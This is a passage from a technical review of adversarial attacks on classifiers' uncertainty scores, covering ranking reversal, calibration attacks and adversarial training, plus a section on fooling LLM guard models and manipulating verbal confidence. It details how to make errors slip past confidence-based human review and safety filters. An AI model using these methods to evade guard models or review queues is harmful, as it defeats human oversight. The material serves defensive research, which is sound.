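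Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tested the method against several unseen attacks. With batches of ten images and a perturbation limit of 4/255 per pixel, it detected almost every attacked batch, at least 24.8 percentage points more than earlier methods. By comparison, a test based on average features detected 91% of attacked batches of 100 images but only 59% of batches of 20.

An alarm means that the batch differs from the reference set, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can cause this too. The alarm also does not identify the altered inputs, so an analyst may have to check the whole batch. At a 5% false-alarm rate, an operator who tested 10,000 ordinary files a month in batches of ten would get about 50 false alarms, with 500 files to check. An attacker's single file would make up only 10% of a batch of ten, while the lowest share of attacked images in the mixed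 batches that Zhou and colleagues describe is 20%.

Unlike Feinman and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues tested an adaptive attack, and they report that USAD remained robust against it. But a failed attack is weaker evidence of security than a successful one is of vulnerability. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on dropout variance also failed more often than not, and the detector would have looked fairly secure if they had stopped there.

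## Experiments: attacks aimed at the uncertainty score

An attacker can usually lower a classifier's uncertainty with a smaller change to the input than it takes to change the label, because the input can move away from the decision boundary instead of across it. Suppose a two-class filter gives a file a logit gap of 3, which means an entropy of 0.191 nats. Widening the gap to 6 lowers the entropy to 0.017. To reach the same entropy with the opposite label, the attacker has to move the gap to −6, a change of 9 instead of 3, and the entropy rises to 0.693 at the boundary.

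Ledda and colleagues measured this difference on CIFAR-10. Their classifiers average $S$ predictions $p_s$, which come from dropout passes or from the members of an ensemble. Let $\bar p$ be the average. The minimum variance attack makes the predictions agree with each other:

$$\min_\delta\;\frac1S\sum_s\|p_s(x+\delta)\|^2-\|\bar p(x+\delta)\|^2$$

The stabilising attack raises the average probability of the class $c$ that the model already favours:

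$$\min_\delta\;-\ln \bar p_c(x+\delta)$$

The auto-target attack uses the same formula but sets $c$ to the most likely wrong class, so it also forces an error. The limit on the change to each pixel was between 1/255 and 8/255.

With dropout, the stabilising attack lowered both entropy and variance more than the auto-target and minimum variance attacks did. The auto-target attack was less effective at small budgets because it raised uncertainty before lowering it, and in some networks it was still less effective at 8/255. Accuracy did not fall under the stabilising and minimum variance attacks, except with the distance-based method DUQ, where forcing an error also lowers uncertainty.

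### Reversing the ranking

Lowering the uncertainty of every input need not change their order, and the order determines which cases go to a human. Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), attack the order directly. If $\kappa(x)$ is the model's confidence in its predicted label, the altered image is

$$\tilde x=\begin{cases}x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla\kappa(x) & \text{if the prediction is right,}\\ x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla\kappa(x) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

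The attack lowers the model's confidence in correct predictions and raises it in incorrect ones. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack halves $\varepsilon$ and tries again, up to a fixed number of times. If every attempt changes the label, the attack leaves the image as it was. The predicted labels therefore stay the same, and so does the accuracy.

They tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage. A ResNet-50 with 76.0% accuracy would score 3.1% if it ranked every right prediction above every wrong one, about 24% if it ranked them at random, and 58.2% if it ranked every wrong prediction first. It scored 7.0% before the attack and 43.7% under an attack with $\varepsilon=0.005$ (with colour values scaled from 0 to 1), so ranking predictions by its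 confidence became much worse than ranking them at random.

For this result, the attacker saw only the network's predicted labels and computed the gradients on ten substitute ResNet-50 networks. The substitutes worked less well against a different architecture, raising EfficientNetB0's score from 6.9% to 18.5%. When the attacker had full access to EfficientNetB0 and used the same $\varepsilon$, almost all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong, although its accuracy was still 77.7%.

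Even a budget of $\varepsilon=0.0005$ doubled the ResNet-50's score to 14.2%. This budget is an eighth of the step between neighbouring colour values in an ordinary 8-bit image, so an attacker who had to submit such an image file could not store the change. The larger budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 steps.

Other ways of computing uncertainty helped only partly. At $\varepsilon=0.005$, the score of an ensemble of five ResNet-50 networks rose from 6.4% to 27.9% when the substitutes were also ResNet-50s, and to 18.2% when they had other architectures. SelectiveNet has a separate output for deciding when to abstain. Its error rate on accepted CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.67% to 7.7% when the attack targeted that output, and to 8.3% when it targeted the softmax confidence instead. With dropout, too, attacking the ordinary softmax score did more damage at larger budgets than attacking the dropout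 entropy. An attacker may therefore not need to know which score the operator uses.

### Why ordinary monitoring misses it

Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident about. If the lender monitors accuracy, it will notice a standard attack that flips many labels, but not an attack that leaves the labels unchanged and makes the model most confident about applicants who will default.

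The malware filter from earlier, which misclassifies 80 of 1,000 files and refers 100, shows what happens to the review queue.

| | Before the attack | After a complete reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all files | 92% | 92% |
| Files referred | 100 | 100 |
| Errors among referred files | 30 | 0 |
| Errors among accepted files | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 80 of 900 (8.9%) |

The number of referrals stays at 100 because review capacity sets the threshold. The analysts find that the filter was right about every file they received, which could look like an improvement. The operator has to check accepted files to notice the damage. A random sample of 200 would contain about 11 errors before the attack and 18 after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

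Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that their attacker needs the true labels, and suggest that the attacker could get them from an accurate model of its own. The experiment also lets the attacker alter every image, whereas malware authors can alter only their own files, but this difference matters less than it seems. Malware authors know their files are malicious, and if all 80 errors are their files, they only have to raise the filter's confidence in those. The 30 that were in the review band then leave it, other files take their places, and the filter accepts all 80 errors, as it does after a complete reversal.

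### Making unfamiliar inputs look familiar

A filter should be unsure about a malware family that appeared after training. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether an attacker with full access to the model can remove that kind of doubt. They took images that belong to none of the classes in the training data and minimised

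$$-\ln p_{\hat y}(x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\hat y$ is the class the model already considers most likely. This is the stabilising attack again, applied to inputs for which every available label is wrong.

Networks trained on handwritten digits received images of letters, and networks trained on the objects in CIFAR-10 received photographed house numbers. The system rejected an image if every class had a probability below 0.9. Two of the four methods, DUE and SNGP, feed a neural network's features into a Gaussian process. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method rejected before and after the attack, which had a budget of 0.1 for letters and 0.016 for house numbers.

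| Method | Letters | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 44% → 26% | 53% → 43% |
| DUQ | 98% → 78% | 100% → 72% |
| DUE | 69% → 1% | 95% → 81% |
| SNGP | 80% → 17% | 90% → 2% |

DUE failed almost completely on letters but performed fairly well on house numbers, so results on one dataset are a poor guide to results on another. With a budget of 0.063, DUQ rejected only 4% of house numbers.

The ensemble's results are hard to interpret because it faced a one-step attack, while the other methods faced ten-step attacks. Under the largest attack budget, its rejection rate for house numbers rose to 76%, higher than without an attack, perhaps because one long step overshot the region of high confidence. A stronger attack might have done much more damage.

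Ledda and colleagues ran 150-step attacks on ensembles of five networks and on networks with dropout. They mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, which the networks had not seen in training, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images. As the attack budget grew, the networks began to reject CIFAR-10 images before CIFAR-100 images.

In Ledda and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 alone, ensembles were the least robust. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the variance of the ensemble's predictions fell to about one millionth, compared with one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, call ensembles relatively resilient and found that larger ones resisted better. The findings are compatible because Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network, while Ledda and colleagues compared them with dropout networks.

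This kind of attack strengthens whichever label the filter already assigns, so it helps a malware author only when the filter rates a new family as slightly more likely to be benign. If the filter rates the family as more likely to be malware, the attack would only increase its confidence in that label, so the author would have to change the label first.

### Attacks on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, study both directions. For an input with predicted class $k$, they minimise one of two quantities while requiring that the predicted class stay the same:

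$$\text{over-confidence: } 1-p_k(\tilde x),\qquad \text{under-confidence: } p_k(\tilde x)-\max_{j\ne k}p_j(\tilde x).$$

Neither requires the true label. Their maximum miscalibration attack does, because it applies the over-confidence attack to wrong predictions and the under-confidence attack to right ones. In the worst case, every wrong prediction has confidence 1 and every right one has the minimum, $1/K$ for $K$ classes. If the accuracy is $q$, the expected calibration error is then

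$$(1-q)+q\Big(1-\frac1K\Big)=1-\frac qK.$$

For a two-class malware filter with 92% accuracy, this limit is 0.54.

They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 using only the probabilities it returned. Its accuracy stayed at 88.1%.

| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.052 |
| Over-confidence | 99.6% | 0.124 |
| Under-confidence | 46.5% | 0.540 |
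| Maximum miscalibration | 50.2% | 0.606 |

The over-confidence attack seems mild by this measure, and on other datasets it lowered the calibration error. A ResNet-50 trained on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, was slightly underconfident, with an accuracy of 96.6% and an average confidence of 93.6%. The attack raised its average confidence to 99.2%, and the calibration error fell from 0.035 to 0.028. An operator who monitored calibration would have seen an improvement, even though a wrong prediction at 99% confidence passes almost any confidence threshold.

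Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images that began near 90% confidence, the ResNet-50 attack needed about 9 queries on average to lower confidence by ten points and about 37 to raise it by ten. The softmax scale partly explains the difference. With two classes, going from 90% to 80% reduces the logit gap by 0.8, while going from 90% to 99% increases the gap by 2.4.

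The attacks were also harder to detect than ordinary adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.998 against a standard black-box attack and 0.78 against the over-confidence version. The AUROC of a detector based on the image's frequency spectrum fell from 1.00 to 0.52, close to chance. However, the search method affected detection as much as the goal did. When the attacker had full access to the model and used projected gradient descent, the two detectors' AUROCs for over-confidence were 0.97 and 0.94.

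Recalibrating the model before the attack did not help much. With temperature scaling, the ResNet-50's calibration error rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.643 after the maximum miscalibration attack. Obadinma and colleagues propose compression scaling, which maps low confidences into a narrow high range, on the assumption that an accurate model should seldom be unsure. This reduced the error after the attack to 0.218. But if the rescaling preserves the files' ranking by confidence, an operator who can refer only a fixed number for review would still refer the same ones.

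An attacker who cannot query the real model often cannot avoid changing the labels it predicts. Obadinma and colleagues prepared under-confidence attacks on one network and applied them to an ensemble of that network and a ResNet-50. The white-box version lowered the ensemble's average confidence from 92.0% to 63.7%, but the ensemble's calibration error under attack was only 0.048. Accuracy cannot differ from average confidence by more than the calibration error, so it must have fallen from at least 89% to below 69%, a drop that a monitor tracking accuracy would have detected.

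### Attacks on Bayesian predictions

A Bayesian model averages its predictions over all the parameter values that the data leave plausible, and the result is its predictive distribution. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* gives two ways to manipulate it. One moves an average under the predictive distribution towards a target $G^*$:

$$\min_{x'}\;\big\|\mathbb E_{y\mid x'}[g(x',y)]-G^*\big\|^2$$

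To make a classifier uncertain, the attacker lets $g$ represent the label as a vector with a 1 for the class and zeros elsewhere. The average is then the vector of class probabilities, and the target is $1/K$ for every class. The other attack moves the whole distribution towards one that the attacker has chosen, $\pi_A$:

$$\min_{x'}\;K\big(\pi_A(y)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x')\big)$$

Here $K(\cdot\|\cdot)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\pi_A$ puts all its probability on one class $c$, this reduces to $-\ln p_c(x')$, the quantity that Zeng and colleagues minimise. With the Bayesian version, the attacker can also target any distribution in between, including one that looks ordinary.

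A linear regression shows how the amount of data limits such attacks. The variance of the prediction at input $x$ is

$$\underbrace{x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where $\Lambda$ grows with the training data. The noise $\sigma^2$ is the same everywhere, so changing the input cannot affect it. The attacker can only move the input away from the training data, where the epistemic part is larger. In the paper's example, with two standardised features and a noise variance of 1, an input has to be about 26 standard deviations from the centre to double the variance after 700 training examples, but only about 3.3 after 10.

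More training data does less to protect a classifier, because its task noise depends on the input. An attacker who moves a file from a region where 99% of files are benign to one where half are malicious raises the file's aleatoric uncertainty, however much data the model was trained on.

The classification experiment used a small Bayesian neural network trained on handwritten digits. Before the attack, digits had low entropy and images of letters had high entropy. Within a Euclidean distance of 0.5, the attack raised the entropy of digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for recognising unfamiliar images. Lowering the entropy of letters was harder, but at the same distance the attack almost removed the difference in entropy between digits and letters. In a balanced mixture, accuracy on the images with the lowest entropy dropped sharply at every level of coverage.

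The attacker in these experiments knew the model, but a separate test on wine ratings limited what the attacker knew. The attacker altered a wine's reported measurements to raise both the mean and the spread of its predicted quality. Not knowing the network's design, or having only a third of the training data, made little difference. Knowing only the 7 least predictive of the 11 measurements made the attack much less effective.

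The attacks compare as follows.

| Attack | Effect on uncertainty | True labels needed? | Access to the model | Predicted label | Uncertainty measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galil and El-Yaniv | Higher for right predictions, lower for wrong ones | Yes | Predicted labels plus substitutes, or full | Kept | Softmax confidence; total entropy with dropout |
| Zeng and colleagues | Lower | No | Full | May change, but always wrong | Total entropy and highest probability |
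| Ledda and colleagues, stabilising | Lower | No | Full | May change, but accuracy did not fall | Entropy (as aleatoric), variance (as epistemic) |
| Obadinma and colleagues, over- or under-confidence | Either | No | Returned probabilities, or full | Kept | Softmax confidence |
| Obadinma and colleagues, maximum miscalibration | Higher for right predictions, lower for wrong ones | Yes | Returned probabilities, or full | Kept | Softmax confidence |
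| *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* | Either | No | Full, with some tests of partial knowledge | May change | Total entropy |

All of these classification results are for images, which an attacker can alter more freely than a working program.

### Language models as filters

Companies that run chatbots often use a second language model, called a guard model, to label users' requests and the chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. The guard model outputs its label as a word, and its confidence is the probability of that word under a softmax over only the two possible words' logits.

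Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine open guard models from 2023 and 2024 on 12 datasets. When classifying user requests, the best-calibrated model, WildGuard, had an average calibration error of 14.4%. Most models were over 90% confident in most of their verdicts, but were wrong more often than that confidence implies. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the answers being classified. Llama-Guard's calibration error ranged from 10.5% on one chatbot's answers to 49.4% on another's.

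They then used requests written as jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a chatbot to give harmful answers despite its safety training. Jailbreaks target the chatbot's behaviour and perhaps the guard's verdict, but not the guard's confidence. Calibration was generally worse on the requests than on the answers, possibly because the requests differed more from ordinary text. WildGuard still classified the requests well, with an F1 score of 92.8% (which combines the share of harmful requests it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct), but its calibration error was 34.9%.

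If both figures follow the standard definitions, most of that calibration error must come from under-confidence. An F1 score of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of verdicts were wrong, and over-confident verdicts can add at most that error rate to the calibration error. At least 21.5 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than their confidence suggested. With a fixed threshold, such a guard would send reviewers many requests that it had already classified correctly.

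Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the calibration without retraining. Temperature scaling worked better for answers, and contextual calibration worked better for requests. Contextual calibration uses an input without content to estimate the model's bias towards one verdict, then corrects for that bias, and it needs no labelled examples.

Some language models reveal no logits, so users ask them to state their confidence in words or as a percentage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how stable such statements are. If $C$ is the stated confidence, the attacker looks for a differently worded input $\hat X$ that solves

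$$\min_{\hat X}\,C(\hat X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \operatorname{Sim}(X,\hat X)>\tau,$$

where Sim measures how close the new wording is in meaning to the original. The attacker needs only the model's written output. Some attacks altered the wording of the question or the instructions, and others added text to the instructions that lowered confidence on many questions at once.

The tests covered general, medical and legal questions, mainly with GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 3 model, and with larger models as a check. The attacks reduced average confidence by up to 30%. Although the attacker optimised only for lower confidence, the attacks also changed many answers, including, in the most extreme case, every answer that was originally correct. In a two-class softmax filter, the label changes only when confidence in it falls below 50%. The percentage a language model outputs has no such link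 to its answer, so it can stay at 90% when the answer changes.

Obadinma and Zhu found that most of the common defences they tried were ineffective, and some made matters worse. They tested models from 2024 or earlier on question answering, not content filtering, so the size of the effect may differ for current filters. The attacks also only lowered confidence. This would make a filter that refers doubtful posts send more of them to reviewers, but someone trying to get a harmful post accepted would need the model to be confident that it was safe.

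## Experiments: what adversarial training does to uncertainty

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to give the same label when an attacker alters the input. Recent studies disagree about whether it also protects the uncertainty score, but they measure different things. Ledda and colleagues measure how far an attacker can move the score, and conclude that adversarially trained networks resist attacks on uncertainty without any special defence. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) measures whether the score is higher for errors than for correct predictions, and finds that several forms of adversarial training make the score a worse guide to a network's errors.

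### How far an attacker can move the score

The uncertainty span of an image is the highest entropy an attacker can give it minus the lowest:

$$\text{span}(x)=H\big(p(x+\delta_{\text{under}})\big)-H\big(p(x+\delta_{\text{over}})\big).$$

Ledda and colleagues find the lowest uncertainty with the stabilising attack. To find the highest, they minimise $-\frac1K\sum_k\ln p_k(x+\delta)$, which is smallest when all $K$ classes are equally likely. Both searches use 150 steps of projected gradient descent.

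They tested 23 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of models trained to withstand adversarial examples. Fifteen classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet images. For each dataset, they attacked 8,000 test images, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

The mean span, or how far an attacker could move the entropy on average, ranged from 0.335 to 0.920 nats on CIFAR-10 (15% to 40% of the 2.30 maximum) and from 1.348 to 2.272 nats on ImageNet (20% to 33% of the 6.91 maximum). These ranges leave out a CIFAR-10 network with a span of 0.149 nats, which the researchers mark as unreliable. Its design hides the gradients that the attack needs, so a different attack might find a much wider span.

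The table shows some of the networks. Under-confidence is the accuracy minus the average confidence, so a negative value means over-confidence.

| Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack on labels | Mean span | Under-confidence, clean images | Under-confidence after over-confidence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues (2022) | 85.7% | 52.5% | 0.335 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
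| CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues | 92.2% | 67.7% | 0.347 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues | 93.3% | 71.1% | 0.368 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues | 87.0% | 49.3% | 0.821 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues | 93.7% | 63.9% | 0.920 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet, Liu and colleagues (ConvNeXt-L) | 78.0% | 58.5% | 1.348 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 62.6% | 29.2% | 2.272 | 0.06 | −0.20 |

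The mean can hide large differences between images. The under-confidence attack left some images with an entropy near 0.1 and raised others to about 1.6 in four of the CIFAR-10 networks, including the one by Engstrom and colleagues. An attacker who can choose which images to submit would pick those whose entropy the attack can raise.

All 23 classifiers are defended, so these spans don't show how much adversarial training helped. The paper's only direct comparison is in image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. With a limit of 8/255, the mean span was 2.64 nats for an ordinary network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a maximum of 3.04. The two networks also have different architectures, so adversarial training may not account for all of the difference.

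One attack in the segmentation experiment pushes every pixel towards the same class to lower uncertainty, which is highest along the borders between objects. When this attack failed to change the robust network's labels, it raised uncertainty instead. Ledda and colleagues therefore combined it with the stabilising attack.

### Hiding unfamiliar images

A filter with a narrow average span can still fail on the inputs that matter most. Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had not seen in training, then lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images. The AUROC here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image has higher entropy than a random familiar one, so below 0.5 the unfamiliar images tend to look safer.

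For the network by Xu and colleagues, the AUROC fell from 0.840 without an attack to 0.587 with a limit of 4/255 and 0.348 with 8/255. The other five networks in this test began between 0.816 and 0.836 and ended between 0.642 and 0.676. An operator who chose a filter by how well it separated the two groups on clean images would therefore have picked the network that separated them worst under attack.

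The attack did less damage when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. The AUROC of the network by Xu and colleagues fell from 0.943 to 0.914. The other five networks had AUROCs of only 0.602 to 0.777 before the attack, although digits look nothing like the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Ledda and colleagues suggest that these low scores arise because entropy reflects aleatoric uncertainty, whereas the uncertainty about digits is epistemic.

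### Does higher entropy make over-confidence harder?

Ledda and colleagues prove, for two classes, that adversarial training raises entropy on clean inputs. They then argue informally that this makes over-confidence attacks harder, because an attacker must reduce the entropy by more to reach a given value.

This is plausible, but the proof does not cover it, because the attacker's success also depends on how far each alteration moves the output. Suppose an ordinary network gives an image a logit gap of 3 and an adversarially trained one gives it a gap of 1. To reach a gap of 6, the attacker has to add 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. If the attacker's budget allows adding at most 2 to the first gap and 5 to the second, only the attack on the adversarially trained network succeeds. Adversarial training normally makes outputs less sensitive to alterations, which would rule out this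 case, but that source of robustness is separate from the higher starting entropy.

The earlier two-class example shows the same thing under the paper's own assumptions. An attacker could raise the adversarially trained output from 0.68 to 0.98, lowering its entropy to 0.098 nats, below the true probability's entropy of 0.199 nats.

The argument that adversarial training protects against under-confidence attacks is that entropy peaks at the decision boundary, which the training makes hard to reach. This argument holds for two classes. With ten classes, a network can give the top class a probability of 20% and each of the others about 8.9%. The label is unchanged, but the entropy is 2.26 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30.

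The calibration results partly support the over-confidence argument. All 14 CIFAR-10 networks with reliable results were under-confident on clean images, and only four became over-confident on average after the over-confidence attack, by at most 6 percentage points. On ImageNet, four of the eight networks became over-confident, by 12 to 28 points. The researchers describe the theory as a guide for research and acknowledge that its assumptions may not hold in practice.

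### Do errors still look uncertain?

Sournac and colleagues compared selective classifiers trained with seven methods, using the same networks, training budget and attacks for each method. They trained every model with three random seeds and four kinds of data augmentation, which varies the training images by cropping, masking or recolouring them. They tested the models on clean images, images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and images altered by AutoAttack to make the model predict the wrong label.

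Their main measure is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalised risk is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and misclassified, whereas selective risk is calculated over accepted inputs only. The AUGRC averages generalised risk over every level of coverage, and lower is better.

It can also be written in terms of the error rate $e$ and the AUROC for errors. Pick one input at random and use the uncertainty of a second random input as the threshold. The AUGRC is the probability that the first input is an error and the filter accepts it. If both inputs are errors, the first is the more certain one half the time. If only the first is an error, it gets through when it ranks as more certain than a correct prediction, which has a probability of $1-\text{AUROC}$. Therefore

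$$\text{AUGRC}=\tfrac12e^2+e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC}).$$

The malware filter that misclassifies 80 of 1,000 files would score 0.3% with a perfect ranking and 4% with a random one. The perfect score is above zero because the filter accepts all 80 errors at full coverage.

The results below use CIFAR-10, the larger of two networks and the simplest augmentation. TRADES trains on clean labels and penalises differences between the predictions for clean and attacked images. IKL-AT does the same with another measure of difference. AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. EV-AT is the researchers' own method.

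| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, AutoAttack | AUROC, 20-step attack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 0.868 | 0.975 | 0.777 | 2.8% | 12.3% |
| Plain with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 0.851 | 0.966 | 0.766 | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.776 | 3.8% | 12.8% |
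| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 0.810 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 3.6% | 11.3% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 0.814 | 0.932 | 0.776 | 3.5% | 11.3% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 0.857 | 0.970 | 0.791 | 2.2% | 10.7% |

Compared with plain adversarial training, IKL-AT raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 4.6 points but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors, from 0.868 to 0.814 on clean images and from 0.975 to 0.932 on attacked ones. Its AUGRC on clean images was also worse. Averaged over all thresholds, 35 of every 1,000 clean images were misclassified but accepted, compared with 28 for the plain network. The two networks are almost equally accurate on clean images, so this difference is almost entirely due to how well they rank errors as more uncertain than correct predictions.

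The researchers say that IKL-AT and TRADES with AWP have a comparatively weak AUGRC under attack, but in the table only EV-AT has a lower (better) value. The AUROC shows that the ranking did get worse, but the AUGRC also improves with accuracy, and when about half the predictions are wrong, accuracy determines most of it. With a perfect ranking, plain training would score 11.7% under AutoAttack and IKL-AT 9.6%.

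With all four augmentations, IKL-AT has a lower AUGRC than plain training under AutoAttack and a higher one on clean images. An operator who switched to IKL-AT would thus accept fewer errors under this attack but more when there is no attack. Averaged over clean and attacked images and all augmentations, the AUGRC is 8.00% for IKL-AT and 7.85% for plain training.

The choice of attack also affects how easily errors can be recognised. Errors were easier to recognise under AutoAttack than on clean images, probably because AutoAttack returns the original image when it cannot change the label. The correct predictions in that test are therefore for unaltered images, while the errors are for altered images that may lie near the decision boundary. The 20-step attack alters every image. Under that attack, all the AUROCs in the table are between 0.766 and 0.791, and the difference between plain training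 and IKL-AT disappears.

### Evidential adversarial training

EV-AT tries to keep the whole predictive distribution stable. The network produces Dirichlet outputs $\alpha_k$, and training works in four steps:

1. Compute $\eta_k=\ln\alpha_k$ for the clean image.
2. Search for the alteration within the budget that changes these values most.
3. Compute a loss on the clean image that rewards evidence for the right class and penalises evidence for the others.
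4. Add a penalty for the difference between the clean and altered $\eta$, and update the network.

The total loss is

$$L=L_{\text{clean}}\big(\alpha(x),y\big)+w\,D\big(\eta(x),\eta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty and $D$ is the measure of difference from IKL-AT. Working with logarithms limits changes in both the probabilities and the total evidence $\alpha_0$. If no $\eta_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, the total evidence changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$ and each probability by at most $e^{2\rho}$. For $\rho=0.1$, these factors are about 1.11 and 1.22. A filter's decision to accept or refer an image therefore stays the same unless its entropy was already near the threshold. Training reduces the drift but does not guarantee any particular $\rho$ on new images.

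Averaged over the four augmentations, EV-AT had a mean accuracy of 71.8% on clean and attacked images, compared with 70.3% for TRADES with AWP, the best earlier method. Its AUGRC was 6.5%, compared with 7.7%. To find out which parts of the method mattered, Sournac and colleagues changed them one at a time, using a single augmentation:

| Version | Mean accuracy | Mean AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5% | 6.7% |
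| Ordinary loss on clean images | 69.6% | 7.9% |
| Without AWP | 68.5% | 8.2% |
| Penalty on probabilities instead of $\eta$ | 64.6% | 10.4% |
| Without the penalty | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Ordinary attack on labels in step 2 | 71.3% | 6.4% |

The last row suggests that adversarial training does not need an attack aimed at the evidence, since training with an ordinary attack gave a slightly better AUGRC. A model can rank its errors well when its accuracy is low. The version with a penalty on probabilities had an accuracy of only 37.6% under AutoAttack, but its AUROC for errors was 0.993.

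Much of EV-AT's advantage over plain adversarial training comes from higher accuracy. Plain adversarial training had the higher AUROC with three of the four augmentations when averaged over clean images and AutoAttack, although EV-AT ranked errors better under the 20-step attack. Plain adversarial training also had the lower AUGRC for two augmentations with the smaller network on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 with the simplest augmentation, IKL-AT reached 30.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 27.8% for EV-AT.

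All the attacks in this evaluation try to change the label. An over-confidence attack on images that EV-AT already misclassifies would be a harder test, because the attacker would only have to keep the wrong label and lower the entropy.

### Entropy attacks on a Bayesian network

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, did attack entropy directly. They object that ordinary adversarial training prepares for one fixed attack, although the defender does not know what the attacker will do. They instead describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs, $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training looks for a distribution $q$ over the weights that maximises

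$$\mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\Big[\sum_i\mathbb E_{x_i'}\ln p(y_i\mid x_i',\theta)\Big]-K\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on the altered inputs, and the second keeps $q$ close to the prior distribution $p(\theta)$. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case with one attack, known with certainty, and a single set of weights.

They trained networks on handwritten digits and attacked them with altered images within a Euclidean distance of 2 from the originals. The log loss in the table is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the true label. A network that gave all ten digits equal probability would score 2.30.

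| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 50-step attack on labels | Accuracy, entropy attack | Log loss, clean | Log loss, entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 6% | 89% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial training | 87% | 14% | 79% | 2.82 | 3.24 |
| One-step attack with random noise | 96% | 67% | 93% | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Mixture of random attacks | 97% | 70% | 94% | 0.22 | 0.43 |

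The entropy attack is designed only to raise uncertainty, but it also lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87% to 79%. The undefended network's accuracy fell by about as much, from 96% to 89%, and remained higher. In this experiment, adversarial training gave no protection against an under-confidence attack.

The result is weak evidence about well-trained robust networks, because this one was barely robust. It was trained on one-step attacks and was only 14% accurate against the 50-step attack on labels. It was also not under-confident. Its log loss was 2.82 with 87% accuracy, which is worse than giving every digit the same probability. This is possible only if the network put almost no probability on the true label in many of its errors. Ledda and colleagues' explanation relies on under-confidence, so it would not apply to this network. Adding random noise to the one-step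 attacks raised accuracy against the 50-step attack to 67%, which also suggests that the weakness came from this version of adversarial training.

Arce and colleagues also attacked the ranking of images by entropy. They mixed equal numbers of digits and clothing pictures, raised the entropy of the digits while trying to change their labels, and lowered the entropy of the clothing. The filter then discarded the half of the images with the highest entropy. On the remaining images, the networks trained on a mixture of attacks, or on attacks from a second network, were more accurate at every attack strength than defences that try to reconstruct the clean input at test time.

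### A narrow span and a good ranking

Two hypothetical filters show why both main findings can hold. Within the attacker's budget, the first always gives a confidence between 55% and 60%. Its span is at most 0.015 nats, but if it gives its errors 58% and its correct predictions 57%, it refers correct predictions to humans before errors. The second gives correct predictions between 90% and 99% and errors between 60% and 85%, depending on the alteration. Its spans are about 0.27 and 0.25 nats, but no alteration within the budget can give an error higher confidence than a correct prediction. A ranking is secure if the attacker can't close the entropy gap between errors and correct predictions, even by altering both.

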